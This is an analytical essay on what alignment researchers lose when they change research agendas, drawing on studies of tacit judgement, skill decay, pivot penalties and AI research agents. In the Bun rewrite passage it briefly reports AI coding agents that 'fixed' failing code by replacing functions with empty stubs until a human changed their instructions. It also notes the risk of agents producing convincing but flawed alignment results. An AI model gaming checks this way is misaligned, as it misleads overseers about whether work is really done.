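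Another part is knowing which published results will hold up. Readers learn to distrust results from one model, one random seed or a few hand-picked examples. Someone who has watched many results in an agenda fail also knows that agenda's particular weaknesses, such as a measure that goes up whenever the model's output becomes garbled. This knowledge is rarely published because people seldom publish failed replications.

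Choosing the informative experiment is the skill that takes longest to learn. Suppose a researcher thinks a hypothesis is as likely to be true as false and can run only one of two experiments. Experiment A gives a positive result 90% of the time if the hypothesis is true and 80% of the time if it is false. Experiment B gives one 70% of the time if the hypothesis is true and 10% of the time if it is false. Overall, A gives a positive result 85% of the time, but that result raises the researcher's confidence only from 50% to 53%. B gives a positive result only 40% of the time, but that result raises confidence to about 88%. A negative result lowers confidence to 33% after A and to 25% after B, so B is more informative whether the result is positive or negative.

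Anyone can do this calculation once the four percentages are known. Experts are better at guessing the percentages in advance because they have seen how similar experiments turned out.

Some parts of a researcher's judgement survive a move because they are useful in any agenda that has evidence. They include the habit of asking what the result would look like if the hypothesis were false, a sense of how long things take, a willingness to drop a project, and a knowledge of statistics. Knowing what percentages to expect is specific to one agenda. A researcher who moves from interpretability to debate experiments still knows to ask how often human judges would be right without any debate, but might guess 50% where a specialist would guess 75%. Even the general skills carry over only partly to agent foundations, which has almost no experiments.

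### Why alignment researchers may not "stack"

If judgement is hard to pass from one person to another, adding people to an agenda may speed it up less than one would hope. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on alignment theory, made a similar argument in *AI alignment researchers don't (seem to) stack* (2023). Researchers would stack if a team four times as large finished in about a quarter of the time. Soares observed that when someone with the vision to open up a promising direction joins the field, they start a new one. He named five such people and saw little overlap between their programmes. He thought helpers and administrative support might speed up any one of them by a factor of about two.

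He does not think anyone is at fault, since many sciences began with individuals going their own way and later generations following whoever had succeeded. But he finds it worrying, because it would mean that recruiting does little to bring forward a solution. In his deliberately crude model, every path takes 30 years to reach a solution, so the field finishes 30 years after the first person started, however many others join.

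Some of the replies discuss that model. One commenter likened researchers to people searching a landscape separately, each guided by intuition. Each takes a while to get anywhere useful, but several searchers will still find the good places sooner than one, until the landscape becomes crowded. If it were crowded, researchers would regularly find that someone else had already tried their ideas. The commenter, an outsider to alignment, guessed that this was rare.

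How much sooner the first solution arrives depends on how much the paths vary in length. If every length between 25 and 35 years is equally likely, four independent paths produce their first solution after 27 years on average, against 30 for a single path. If each path instead has the same chance of success every year, with an average wait of 30 years, the lengths vary much more, and the first of four independent paths succeeds after 7.5 years on average, a quarter of the time. In that case the researchers' efforts do add up, even though they don't work together. Soares allows that real paths vary and that extra people help somewhat, so the disagreement is about how much the paths vary, which nobody knows. If all the paths depend on the same missing idea, they are not independent, and the gain is smaller.

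Another objection is that Soares looked at people with a vision of their own, and most of his examples worked on theory. Hundreds of researchers work on iterative alignment, so many people do join agendas that others began. Soares would probably reply that much of that work is incremental and will not change the overall outlook, which makes this another dispute about r.

The factor of two implies that a researcher who already runs a productive agenda can lose by joining someone else's, even a more valuable one. Suppose a founder produces one unit a month alone and two with five helpers, so each helper adds a fifth of a unit on average. If the researcher joins an agenda three times as valuable as their own, they would add three fifths of what they produced before. That makes r equal to 0.6, too low for the move ever to be worthwhile. For someone without a direction of their own, the comparison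 is with whatever else they could do, and joining may easily be the better choice.

The figure of two is Soares's impression, and it probably understates what helpers add in experimental work, where ten people can run ten experiments. His argument is more convincing for agendas where the standard for progress is mainly in the founder's head. Collins's findings suggest that someone joining such an agenda needs long and frequent contact with the founder, and that a well-written agenda document is a poor replacement. If the founder changes agenda after a year, the joiner will have learned only part of the founder's judgement and will have nobody to learn the rest from.

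### Losing people and losing buildings

Waldinger (2016), in *Bombs, brains, and science*, compared the loss of people with the loss of equipment, using two disasters at German and Austrian universities. In April 1933 the Nazi government passed a law that removed Jewish and politically unwelcome scholars from their posts. From the early 1940s Allied bombing destroyed many university buildings. Waldinger compared changes in output between physics, chemistry and mathematics departments that lost many scientists or buildings and those that lost few.

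This works as an experiment only if the losses had little to do with how the departments were already doing. That is plausible, according to an online essay that summarises the paper and shares its title, *Bombs, Brains, and Science*. Some departments lost nobody and others lost as many as 60% of their professors, and the losses were unrelated to, for instance, how many committed Nazis a department had. The bombing was nearly random because it was so inaccurate, with only about a fifth of the British bombers getting within five miles of their destination.

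Losing 10% of its scientists lowered a department's output by 0.2 standard deviations in the short run, while losing 10% of its buildings lowered it by 0.05. Waldinger found that the effect of losing scientists persisted in the long run, but the effect of the bombing did not. The data run until 1980, almost half a century after the dismissals. By 1970 the bombed departments were doing better than one would expect without the bombing, perhaps because the universities had rebuilt with newer equipment.

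Waldinger estimates that the dismissals reduced the affected departments' total output of papers in leading journals by about a third between 1933 and 1980. The bombing reduced output by about 6% between 1944 and 1980. Output fell most in departments that lost their star scientists. Losing a scientist in the top 5% reduced output by 0.7 to 1.6 standard deviations in the long run.

Output stayed low because departments that had lost their best scientists could no longer attract good new ones. The scientists who stayed seem to have worked as well as before. A team that leaves an agenda may do similar damage, since newcomers choose where to go partly by who is already there. Anyone who applies these figures to a change of agenda is therefore estimating a loss to the old agenda, not to the people who move.

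The departments Waldinger studied lost people for good, while a team that changes agenda keeps its people and loses only part of what they know how to do. The dismissed scientists are a closer comparison, because they had to leave laboratories and colleagues behind. Many of the famous ones did well elsewhere, particularly in Princeton. The dismissed physicists were exceptional, though. They made up 15% of the profession but had received 64% of its citations, and most of them continued with the same subject in a new place.

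Another reason Waldinger's long-run estimate is probably too high as a guide to voluntary moves is that dismissals do more than remove people. A reader of the online essay asked whether the damage would have been as great if the same scientists had died of disease. A university that has just expelled its best people has shown newcomers how it might treat them, while an alignment team that announces a change of plan has done nothing comparable. Voluntary movers can also choose when to move and wind things down gradually, and they tend to leave when their old assets are worth least.

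The figure for buildings could mislead in the opposite direction, because a building is easier to replace than the things inside it that were made for a particular purpose. Equipment in the 1940s was also cheap. The University of Cologne's Institute of Applied Physics claimed damages of a little over $800,000 in 2011 prices, and many single instruments cost more than that today. *What Do Lab Disasters Tell Us about the Importance of Physical Capital* (Max Planck Institute for Innovation and Competition, 2021), by Stefano Baruffaldi and Fabian Gaessler, examines more recent fires, floods and explosions at research institutions. It reports that scientists who lost specialised equipment suffered a large and lasting fall in output, while those who lost only generic equipment recovered quickly.

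Their distinction fits an alignment team's assets better than Waldinger's. Rented computing power and public software are generic, while a code library that one team has built over three years for its own questions is specialised. Baruffaldi and Gaessler also found that scientists in older laboratories, whose equipment was probably closer to obsolete, were more likely to change research direction after a disaster and to recover. Specialised tools seem to keep people working in the direction the tools were built for. An alignment researcher whose tools are going out of date therefore loses less by changing agendas, and may have been staying partly because of those tools.

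### How quickly unused skill fades

Researchers who change agendas can recover part of what they left behind if they return, at least for a while. The earlier rule ignored this option, and its value depends on how quickly their old skills fade.

The best-known figures come from factories, where each doubling of the total number of units made tended to reduce the labour needed per unit, as though the organisation were accumulating a stock of experience. In *The Persistence and Transfer of Learning in Industrial Settings* (1990), Linda Argote, Sara Beckman and Dennis Epple estimated that American shipyards building Liberty ships, standard cargo vessels of the Second World War, kept only about 75% of this stock from one month to the next. At that rate, a yard that stopped work would have about 3% left after a year.

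That is hard to believe, and later work gives lower rates. Peter Thompson's *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?* (2007) returned to the same programme with better data and put the loss at roughly 4% to 6% a month, which leaves between half and two thirds of the experience after a year. Lanier Benkard's *Learning and Forgetting* (2000) found that Lockheed kept about 60% of its experience each year when producing the L-1011 airliner. Some of the apparent forgetting in such data may instead be due to design changes or the loss of experienced workers, though Thompson did not find that staff turnover explained it.

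Individuals also forget skills they stop using. Winfred Arthur and colleagues pooled many experiments on this in *Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention* (1998). The loss was close to nothing on the first day and about 1.4 standard deviations after more than a year. Mental skills faded faster than physical ones.

Alignment research differs from both shipbuilding and laboratory tasks, so these studies give at most a rough range. If judgement faded at the rate Benkard found, a researcher would have about 60% of it left after one year away and a little over a third after two. Relearning is generally quicker than learning the first time, so returning would take less time than these figures suggest. But the researcher would also have to catch up on new work in the field, and in a young subfield that may add more time than faster relearning saves. Continuing to read the old agenda's papers,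 or reviewing a few of them a year, probably slows the loss. It also takes time from learning the new work, so it is worth doing only if a return is a real possibility.

### Whether AI agents leave judgement as the main loss

AI agents write code quickly, which should also reduce B. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Jarred Sumner (2026) describes moving all of Bun, a program he created to run JavaScript, from the programming language Zig to Rust, whose compiler catches many memory errors. Sumner has an interest in the result, because he works at Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, and he used a pre-release version of its Claude Fable 5.

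Up to 64 copies of Claude worked at once to rewrite Bun's 535,496 lines of Zig code in Rust, some writing the new code and others looking for errors in it. The rewrite took 11 days and cost about $165,000 at the prices Anthropic charges for its models. Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have needed a year, and says the team would never have attempted it. Simon Willison, a developer and blogger, searched the copy of Anthropic's coding tool on his own machine, found the names of 563 Rust files, and concluded that the new version of Bun was in everyday use (Willison, 2026).

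The agents relied on existing tests and code, and on human supervision. Bun already had a test suite with over a million checks that did not depend on the language Bun was written in, so the agents had an exact definition of success. They also had the old code to copy from. Sumner spent about three hours settling how to translate common patterns, tried the method on three files before running it on 1,448, and then watched the agents for most of the 11 days. At one point they began to "fix" errors by replacing the faulty functions with empty ones, and he had to change their instructions.

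Even so, 19 known faults got through, all of which the team has since fixed. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. In one case, a check also performed a step that the program needed, and Rust leaves out checks of that kind when it builds the finished program. As with the short wire in the laser, nobody had written down that this detail mattered.

Rebuilding tools for a new agenda is only partly like this. A researcher reproducing a published result can check new code against the published number, which partly serves the purpose of Bun's test suite. Someone who needs new software for debate experiments has no such target and must first decide what the software should do. The $165,000 would buy 1,100 hours, or about seven months of one person's time, at the $150 an hour that Chen and colleagues paid the researchers in their study. That is far below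 three engineer-years, but the expense still matters to a researcher on a small grant. Most alignment code, however, is much smaller than Bun.

Suppose agents cut B from six months to one, while L stays at six and the new agenda is worth one and a half times the old. The shortest horizon that justifies moving then falls from 36 months to 21. Six of the remaining seven months of delay are spent learning, including slowly acquiring judgement, unless agents can supply that judgement too.

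*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested an agent built on Claude Opus 4.8 on the subjects of two AI papers that were not yet public. The agent was given each paper's central question, six days, $3,000 of model use and the computing power to run experiments. It did all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments, and fixed nearly every fault in its set-up on its own. Researchers who had written the original papers then reviewed the agent's papers as they would conference submissions. They rejected both, scoring one 2 and the other 1 out of 6.

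The failures came mostly from poor judgement. The reviewers thought the agents' opening hypotheses were reasonable and close to their own early ideas, but the agents dropped them after small tests on artificial or hand-picked data. In one run, the agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five hours. In the other, the agent failed in a few attempts to build a detector and concluded that no detector of that kind could work, which the reviewer Viet Nguyen called "a huge leap". AI reviewers had pointed out many of the same weaknesses, but the agents added caveats instead of starting again.

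The agent did show some judgement in telling a bug from a finding. When a repeat of one experiment seemed to reverse the main finding, it checked the statistics and found an error. But it could not choose an experiment that would settle the question, or recognise that it had chosen badly.

The sample was only two papers, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written what they were reading and had their own answers to the same questions. Kirgis and colleagues also state that some of the core team have publicly doubted that runaway AI progress is imminent. A different system, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed in similar ways when run on one of the papers, and the team plans to repeat the tests with newer models. The result describes agents of mid-2026 and may soon be out of date.

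Chen and colleagues, who work at or with Anthropic, reached a more optimistic conclusion on alignment itself. Their agents, which also ran on Claude Opus 4.8, looked for training methods that would reduce ten known failures in small language models, including deception, flattery and giving in to attempts to bypass safety rules. For seven of these failures, the team also collected ideas from 28 researchers, who averaged two and a half years in AI safety and had each published on at least one of the ten. For each of the seven, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching.

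The comparison favours the agents. Each researcher had up to eight hours to propose a method and could not revise it after seeing results, whereas the agents' figure is the best of about 150 scored attempts. Chen and colleagues therefore say they don't treat it as a direct contest.

A second test in the study, more relevant to judgement, compared 30 new runs started from a human idea with 30 in which the agents chose their own direction. The human direction made no difference. This is limited evidence that an experienced researcher's sense of where to look is worth little, or that a mover loses little by leaving it behind. All the runs began with a survey of the published literature, so the agents in both groups had already absorbed many human ideas. On flattery, 98% of the agents' methods were versions of one approach that built on earlier published work.

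Chen and colleagues' agents also had a score to improve, which Kirgis and colleagues' agents did not. People had chosen three to five benchmarks for each failure, and the agents worked to raise their results on all of them. When the team let the agents optimise against only one benchmark, the improvement did not carry over to new tests. People therefore did an important part of the research by choosing a good set of measures. With a good measure, the same agents could search for a method faster than specialists, but without one they could not tell when they had answered the question.

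How much judgement a researcher loses by moving thus depends on the new agenda. Where there are trusted benchmarks, a newcomer using AI agents might soon do useful work and develop judgement along the way. Debate theory and agent foundations have no such benchmarks, and much of the work is deciding what would count as progress. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that much alignment research is like this, and that agents working on it could produce convincing results with systematic errors that neither people nor other agents notice. A newcomer is badly placed to catch such errors. They can have the new agenda's tools within weeks and still need a specialist to judge whether the results are meaningful.

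## What happened to the output of scientists who changed subject

If newcomers lack judgement in their new agenda, their first papers there should be weaker than their earlier papers. Nobody seems to have checked this for alignment researchers, but publication databases make it possible to check across science as a whole. *The pivot penalty in research* (Hill, Yin and colleagues, 2025) is the fullest such check and uses tens of millions of papers and patents. Benjamin Jones, who made the burden-of-knowledge argument, is one of its authors.

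### How far a paper lies from its author's earlier work

Hill and colleagues needed a number for how far a researcher has moved, and they took it from reference lists. For each paper, they counted how many of its references went to each journal. They did the same for everything the author had published in the previous three years. Each count is a vector, a list of numbers with one entry per journal. Pivot size compares the two:

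pivot size = 1 − (u · v) / (|u| × |v|)

Here u is the new paper's vector and v is the vector for the earlier papers. Their product u · v is the sum of the products of their matching entries, and the lengths |u| and |v| are the square roots of the sums of their squared entries. The fraction is called the cosine similarity. It equals 1 if the two reference lists are spread over journals in the same proportions and 0 if they have no journal in common, so pivot size runs from 0 for no change to 1 for a complete change.

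Suppose a researcher's papers over the past three years cited 30 articles from a machine-learning journal and 40 from a linguistics journal. Their new paper cites 12 articles from the linguistics journal and 16 from an economics journal. Only the linguistics journal appears in both lists, so u · v is 12 × 40, or 480. The two vectors have lengths 20 and 50, so the cosine similarity is 480 / 1,000, or 0.48, and the pivot size is 1 − 0.48, or 0.52. If a paper has several authors, Hill and colleagues average the authors' pivot sizes.

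Three 2020 papers on COVID-19 illustrate the scale. A researcher who had studied a related coronavirus in camels scored 0.18 for a paper on isolating the new virus. One who had worked on vaccines and immunity for HIV and influenza scored 0.51 for a paper on a vaccine candidate. One who had mostly studied the statistics of urban crime scored 0.95 for a paper on forecasting the epidemic.

Papers that keep their author within the same broad field average a score of about 0.5, and those that take the author into a new one average about 0.7, so a score of 0.5 does not mean that someone has changed subject. Physics World's *Thinking of switching research fields?* (2025) reported the results as a finding about scientists who switch fields, but the comparison also includes papers by people who never left their field.

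### The pivot penalty

Hill and colleagues sorted 25.8 million papers from 1970 to 2015 by pivot size and divided them into 20 groups of equal size. They then calculated each group's hit rate, the share of its papers that were in the top 5% by citations for their field and year. If pivot size made no difference, every group would have a hit rate of about 5%. The hit rate was 7.4% in the group with the smallest pivots and 2.2% in the group with the largest, a decline called the pivot penalty.

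Other measures of impact show a similar pattern. Papers with the smallest pivots received about 30% more citations than the average for their field and year, and those with the largest received about 55% fewer. The penalty remained when the team used 154 broad fields instead of some 40,000 journals. It appeared in 93.5% of the fields with enough papers to test, and the ten exceptions contain only 0.18% of all papers.

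Hill and colleagues compared the tenth of papers with the smallest pivots to the tenth with the largest, at thresholds from the top 10% by citations to the top 0.1%. Small-pivot papers were three to seven times as likely to pass, and large pivots became rarer as the threshold rose. These citation data don't support the idea that a large pivot lowers a researcher's hit rate but improves the chance of doing something extraordinary.

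All of these figures leave out work that never reached a journal. To see how much this matters, the team followed 1.07 million preprints from 2015 to 2018 (papers that authors post online before a journal accepts them). Nearly all of the preprints with the smallest pivots appeared in a journal within five years, but only about two thirds of those with the largest did. Counting the unpublished third as misses would lower the hit rate for the largest pivots from 2.2% to roughly 1.5%. The paper's supplement describes this reduction as two thirds, but its formula gives one third.

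Inventors who change subject face a similar penalty. Hill and colleagues studied 1.72 million American patents granted between 1980 and 2015, using the technology classes of the earlier patents each one cited to measure how far it was from the inventor's previous work. Patents further from that work were less likely to become highly cited. Among patents owned by listed companies, those furthest from the inventor's previous work were also worth less, as measured by the movement in the company's share price on the day the patent was granted. This is useful evidence because investors have little reason to care whether specialists have heard of the inventor.

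The penalty for changing subject has grown over the past five decades in 88% of scientific fields. Jones's argument predicts this, because outsiders have more to learn as knowledge accumulates. Growth in the number of specialised journals could explain some of the trend by making each move look longer. But in the patent data, the penalty grew whether the team used nine broad technology sections or over 200,000 narrow subgroups, so finer categories are probably not the whole explanation.

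### Differences between people, and readers who don't know the author

Part of the gap between 7.4% and 2.2% arises because different people wrote the papers. Scientists who make large pivots may have been cited less to begin with. Hill and colleagues therefore compared papers by the same author, using 3.7 million author-and-paper records from 2005 to 2010. Across all authors, a pivot size of 1 instead of 0 was associated with a hit rate 7.5 percentage points lower. Among papers by the same author, the difference was 4.1 points. The smaller figure is more useful to someone deciding whether to move, because it compares papers by the same person.

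The remaining penalty may exist because readers in the new area don't know the author and overlook good work, or because the author lacks expertise and does worse work. The distinction matters in alignment because a result can be useful even if few people cite it.

To separate the two, the team compared papers by the same author in the same journal, which has roughly the same readers. The penalty fell from 4.1 points to 3.1, so if reputation with a journal's readers is the cause of that fall, it seems to explain about a quarter of the penalty. That share could be too low, because a large journal has many separate groups of readers, and the ones interested in the author's new subject may still not know the name. It could also be too high, because weaker papers tend to end up in weaker journals, so looking only within one journal hides some of the real loss of quality.

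The mix of journals in a paper's reference list is some evidence of expertise. Some pairs of journals are often cited together and others hardly ever are. Earlier research had found that highly cited papers tend to combine mostly common pairings with a few unusual ones. Large-pivot papers had the unusual pairings but lacked the common ones, as one would expect from someone who brings in outside ideas without knowing the literature that specialists take for granted.

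This explains little of the penalty, however. When Hill and colleagues compared papers from 2010 with similar levels of common and unusual pairings of cited journals, a full pivot still lowered the hit rate by 9.8 points, against 10.1 without that adjustment. Most of what large-pivot papers lack therefore does not show up in the journals they cite. Poor judgement about which problems to choose might explain the remaining penalty, but the study did not measure it.

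The penalty for changing subject appeared among early-career and senior scientists, in small and large teams, and with or without a grant. Papers with new co-authors generally had more impact, but even among these, papers further from the authors' earlier work had less. Finding a collaborator in the new agenda should therefore help an alignment researcher, but probably not enough to cancel the penalty.

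### Scientists whose subject lost its foundations

People often change subject because their work is going badly, so a decline across an author's own papers may have caused the move rather than resulted from it. An event that makes some scientists move whether or not they were doing well would avoid this problem. Hill and colleagues used retractions, in which a journal withdraws a published paper, usually because its results are unreliable. Scientists who were building on the withdrawn paper suddenly have a reason to work on something else.

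The study analysed these events with difference-in-differences, which compares the change in an affected group with the change in a similar unaffected one. Suppose the affected scientists' hit rate fell from 8% to 7% after a retraction, while the comparison group's fell from 8% to 7.4%. The affected group fell by 1 percentage point, but 0.6 points of that would probably have happened anyway, so the method attributes the other 0.4 points to the retraction. This estimate is valid only if the two groups would have changed by the same amount without the retraction.

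The team started with 13,455 retracted papers and found 164,988 scientists who had cited one of them before its retraction but had not written it. They compared these scientists with 162,793 others who had similar publication records and had cited other papers from the same journal and year. After the retraction, the affected scientists' pivot size rose by 0.025 relative to the comparison group, and their hit rate fell by 0.4 percentage points. The paper reports these absolute changes as 2.5% and 0.4%. Since the average hit rate is 5%, a drop of 0.4 points is a relative fall of about a twelfth. Among the 18,505 scientists who had cited the retracted paper more than once, pivot size rose by 0.037 and the hit rate fell by 0.7 points.

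Dividing the fall in hit rate by the rise in pivot size gives the implied penalty for a full pivot. For the larger group this is 0.004 / 0.025, or 16 percentage points. The same calculation appears in the paper's supplement with unrounded figures, and the results there look odd compared with the earlier ones.

| Comparison | Fall in hit rate for a pivot size of 1 instead of 0, in percentage points |
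|---|---|
| All authors, 2005–2010 | 7.5 |
| Same author | 4.1 |
| Same author, same journal | 3.1 |
| Retractions, cited at least once | 16.4 |
| Retractions, cited more than once | 19.1 |

A typical scientist's hit rate cannot fall by 16 points after a large move, because it is only 5% to begin with. At best, the 16-point fall describes small moves by frequently cited scientists, and even then it is four times the same-author figure.

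Some of the difference may be real, because people who choose to move can pick a subject that suits them, while those who have to leave may do worse. Errors in measuring pivot size also make the ordinary comparisons understate the penalty, and this method corrects for that.

But dividing one change by the other assumes that retractions lower hit rates only by making scientists change subject. A retraction can also invalidate the result a half-finished project was built on, force scientists to spend months checking old results, and make readers suspicious of every paper on the subject, including those by scientists who stayed. If the same-author figure is right, a rise of 0.025 in pivot size would lower the hit rate by about 0.1 points. The hit rate fell by 0.4 points, so about three quarters of the fall would have come from something other than the change of subject.

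Hill and colleagues discuss the possibility that a retraction devalues a whole area. They point out that this would also reduce citations to the affected scientists' earlier papers, which would make the later fall look smaller than it was. When they counted only the citations each paper received in its first two years, the fall was larger, at 0.7 points. This count corrects for the effect on earlier papers, but it doesn't show how many citations later papers on the discredited subject lost simply because of their subject.

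A similar test in psychology makes the problem more obvious. In 2015, a large project reported that it had tried to repeat 100 published psychology studies and failed with 64 of them. Hill and colleagues identified 843 scientists who had repeatedly cited one of the failures. Their pivot size rose by 0.014 and their hit rate fell by 1.5 percentage points. If pivoting caused the whole fall, a full pivot would at that rate lower the hit rate by over 100 percentage points, which is impossible. The sample is small and the margin of error very wide, so much of this could be chance. But it would also happen if the failed replications had damaged the scientists' work in ways that had little to do with changing subject.

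The retraction study is therefore good evidence that scientists suffer when their subject loses its foundations, but much weaker evidence of how much harm comes from changing subject. An alignment researcher whose agenda has just been discredited will suffer from the loss whether they move or not. The relevant comparison for them is between people who left a damaged subject and people who stayed in it, which the study does not make.

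### Scientists drawn to a new subject

COVID-19 drew scientists towards a subject instead of pushing them away from one. Hill and colleagues found about 95,500 papers on COVID-19 from 2020. The pandemic affected all of science at once, leaving no unaffected group for a difference-in-differences comparison, so they compared COVID papers with other papers from the same year, including ones by the same authors.

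The papers were too new to have many citations, so the team judged each by its journal, using the share of that journal's papers that had become hits between 2000 and 2019. Among COVID papers too, scientists who had moved further from their earlier work published in journals with lower hit rates, but the pattern was less consistent across fields. Larger pivots went with lower impact in 59.5% of 111 fields for COVID papers, compared with 89.5% of 149 fields for other work that year. Some fields had very few COVID papers, which makes their results noisy, but journal editors may also have been more willing than usual to publish newcomers.

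Scientists also adapted by working with more people. COVID papers had on average 1.5 (28%) more co-authors than was normal for their field, and unusually many of these co-authors were new to each other. This did not remove the penalty, either for COVID papers or in the rest of the data.

The pandemic resembles an alignment agenda that suddenly becomes urgent, with many outsiders arriving at once and everybody short of time. An important difference is that newcomers to pandemic research could join thousands of existing specialists in coronaviruses and epidemics, whereas a new alignment agenda may have only a dozen specialists.

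### How often people move and how far

Studies conflict on whether scientists who change topic do better or worse over a career. Zeng, Shen and colleagues (2018), in *Increasing trend of scientists to switch between topics*, measured how often physicists switch. They linked two papers by the same person if they shared a reference, and treated each cluster of linked papers as a topic. A physicist's switching probability is the chance that two consecutive papers belong to different topics. Their main sample was 3,420 physicists who had each published at least 50 papers in American Physical Society journals.

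Switching has become more common over the past century, although the number of topics in a career has hardly changed. Physicists used to work on one topic for some time before moving to the next, but now tend to work on several at once. The 10% of physicists with the most citations per paper switched less than average at every stage of their careers. The 10% with the most papers switched less than average in their first 12 years and more than average afterwards.

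This is weak evidence about what scientists lose by changing agenda, because a physicist who alternates between two familiar topics has a high switching probability but no ramp-up time. Citations may also influence switching, rather than the other way round. Yang, Ke and colleagues (2023), in *Conservative adventurers have more future academic impact*, found the same negative relationship in their own physics data, but also that scientists with successful records were less likely to move into a new area. Among scientists with similar past citations, the relationship between switching and later success almost disappeared.

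*Become a better you*, which measured how far physicists' topics shifted over their careers, points the opposite way from Zeng and colleagues. It compares each physicist's first eight papers with their last eight. Physicists whose topics had changed more were more likely to have later papers that drew more citations than their early ones, even after an adjustment for moves into popular areas. The correlation was 0.78, which is very high for this sort of data, but it is between averages for groups of physicists and doesn't show how much individuals within a group differed. After adjusting for the total number of papers each physicist had written, the study found no relation between the size of the change and how fast they published.

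To be included, a physicist needed at least 16 papers in the same set of journals, so the study leaves out anyone who tried a new area, published nothing and left physics. *Become a better you* acknowledges this survivorship problem, and the effect could be large. Suppose 100 scientists change subject. Sixty become established and their output is worth 20% more than before, while the other 40 stop publishing. A study of the survivors would report a gain of 20%, though the output of all 100 fell by 28%. Comparing those who switched with those who stayed would still be fair if 40% of those who stayed also stopped publishing, but the study has no dropout figures for either group.

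This result and the pivot penalty could both be correct. Hill and colleagues compare each paper with its author's work from the previous three years, so a physicist who moved ten years ago and stayed in the new area no longer counts as pivoting. *Become a better you* mostly measures how well scientists do once they have settled in a new subject. A scientist's first papers there could be worse than their old ones, and their papers ten years later could be better. Most of the physicists also seem to have moved gradually. The change over a whole career correlated at over 0.99 with the average change between neighbouring sets of papers, which suggests that large changes were usually the sum of many smaller ones.

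Yang and colleagues measured how often scientists changed subject (frequency) separately from how far they moved (distance). Frequency is the share of a scientist's papers that include an area absent from that scientist's previous five. Distance is how far a paper's topics are, on average, from those of the previous five, judged by how often topics occur together in the literature. Scientists who move often usually also move far, but about 14% of physicists moved often and stayed close. Yang and colleagues call them "conservative adventurers".

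Scientists who changed subject often but stayed close to their previous work did best. Their later papers received 19% more citations each than those of scientists who moved rarely but far, which was the most favourable comparison, and about 10% more than those of everyone else combined. A similar advantage appeared in chemistry and biomedicine. Scientists who switched from rare, distant moves to frequent, close ones after ten years got 34% more citations per paper than similar scientists who didn't switch, and those who switched the other way got 26% fewer.

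Yang and colleagues do not claim that the pattern causes the success. Their sample includes only people with at least ten papers, so it also leaves out anyone who gave up early, although they report that survival bias does not explain the result for people who changed pattern. Their findings agree with Hill and colleagues' about distance, and suggest that moving often is not a problem in itself. In alignment, the closest equivalent would be a researcher who applies interpretability tools to one safety problem after another, rather than one who spends years on interpretability and then leaves for agent foundations.

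### What citations miss in alignment

None of these studies covers alignment as a separate field, and their methods would measure it badly. Hill and colleagues' database contains journals, conference proceedings, books and preprint servers up to the end of 2020. It would miss LessWrong posts, which were the most common kind of publication among the MATS alumni who answered the programme's survey, so it could not distinguish a newcomer whose post changed other teams' research plans from one whose post nobody read.

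Work inside companies is even harder to see. If a researcher moves from interpretability to building a system that monitors a company's AI agents, the results may never be published. In publication data, this person would look like someone who failed in the new subject and gave up. If companies keep the most useful safety work private, publication data could greatly understate what researchers produce after changing subject.

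Pivot size may also be an inaccurate measure. Machine-learning researchers publish mostly at conferences, and publication databases treat each year's proceedings as a separate journal, so someone who cites last year's papers and then this year's can seem to have changed subject when they haven't. Hill and colleagues suggest this as a reason why the three largest of their ten exceptional fields, including distributed computing, are in computer science, though the larger computer science fields do show the usual penalty. Preprints cause the opposite error, since a debate researcher and an interpretability researcher who both cite papers from the same preprint server will seem closer than they are.

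Citations also depend on how many researchers might cite the work. The studies adjust for field, but they divide all of science into only 154 fields, so a tiny alignment agenda and a huge one could easily fall in the same field. A theorem in agent foundations might interest a few dozen specialists, while a new training method could be useful to hundreds of researchers. Someone who moved from iterative alignment to agent foundations would probably lose citations even if their work was equally good, and someone who moved the other way would probably gain them. Citations are therefore a poor way to estimate r, which compares the value of work in two agendas.

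### Why a penalty per paper is not a ramp-up time

The pivot penalty is measured in hit rates, which are shares of papers, whereas L is a number of months. The penalty therefore can't be used as the cost of learning a new subject. Suppose one researcher publishes a first paper in a new agenda after 3 months and another after 18, and the two papers have the same pivot size and number of citations. The papers count equally in Hill and colleagues' data, although the second researcher took six times as long. The data also leave out months in which a newcomer publishes nothing.

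Changing subject can also bring one of the two costs without the other. Xiang and colleagues found that students who changed subject for their PhD were less likely to graduate at any given point, but were cited as often as the others.

The penalty doesn't show how long recovery takes. Hill and colleagues measure pivot size by comparing each new paper with the author's earlier work. Once that work includes a paper or two in the new subject, pivot size falls, whether or not the author has learned much. To estimate recovery time, researchers would have to follow people from the date of their move and compare their second, third and fourth papers with those of specialists.

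The penalty can correct an estimate of L that counts only how much a newcomer produces and ignores how good it is. Hill and colleagues estimate that papers that take their author into a new broad field are about 40% less likely to be hits. If the chance of a hit is a fair measure of a paper's value, and the shortfall lasts for a year of normal output, the researcher loses the equivalent of 4.8 months, in addition to any months without output. That figure includes differences between the people who move and the people who don't. Scaling it by the ratio of the same-author penalty to the raw one, 4.1 to 7.5, gives about 2.6 months. The length of the shortfall is a guess, and halving or doubling it would halve or double the result.

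## What newcomers bring to a field

The pivot penalty is an average, and many researchers who change subject expect to do better than average because they come from outside the field. Their argument has four premises. Specialists train alike and read the same papers, so they tend to miss the same things. Outsiders know methods that the specialists don't. Those methods would solve some of the field's open problems. And when an outsider solves one, other researchers notice and build on the result. If any premise is false, the newcomer still loses time and assets by moving, and the field gains little.

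The systematic evidence comes from industrial research, biomedicine, mathematics and patents. Alignment has only opinions and a few cases.

### Outsiders who solved what companies could not

InnoCentive is a website where companies post research problems and anyone may compete for a cash prize. *Marginality and Problem Solving Effectiveness in Broadcast Search* (Jeppesen and Lakhani, 2009) studied 166 problems that 26 firms posted there. The firms' own scientists had already failed to solve most of them, in some cases after years of work. Outsiders solved 49 of the 166 problems (29.5%). So specialists sometimes get stuck on problems that other people can solve, although one firm's laboratory is a much smaller group than a whole field.

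A survey of people who had submitted solutions received 320 complete answers, 39 of them from winners. Each person rated how far the problem lay from their own expertise, from 1 (inside it) through 4 (at its boundary) to 7 (outside it). Each extra point raised the odds of winning by 3.3%. The evidence is thin, since the estimate is significant only at the 10% level and weakens further when solvers who worked in teams are excluded. The average rating was 2.9, so the typical entrant was working inside their own field or near its edge.

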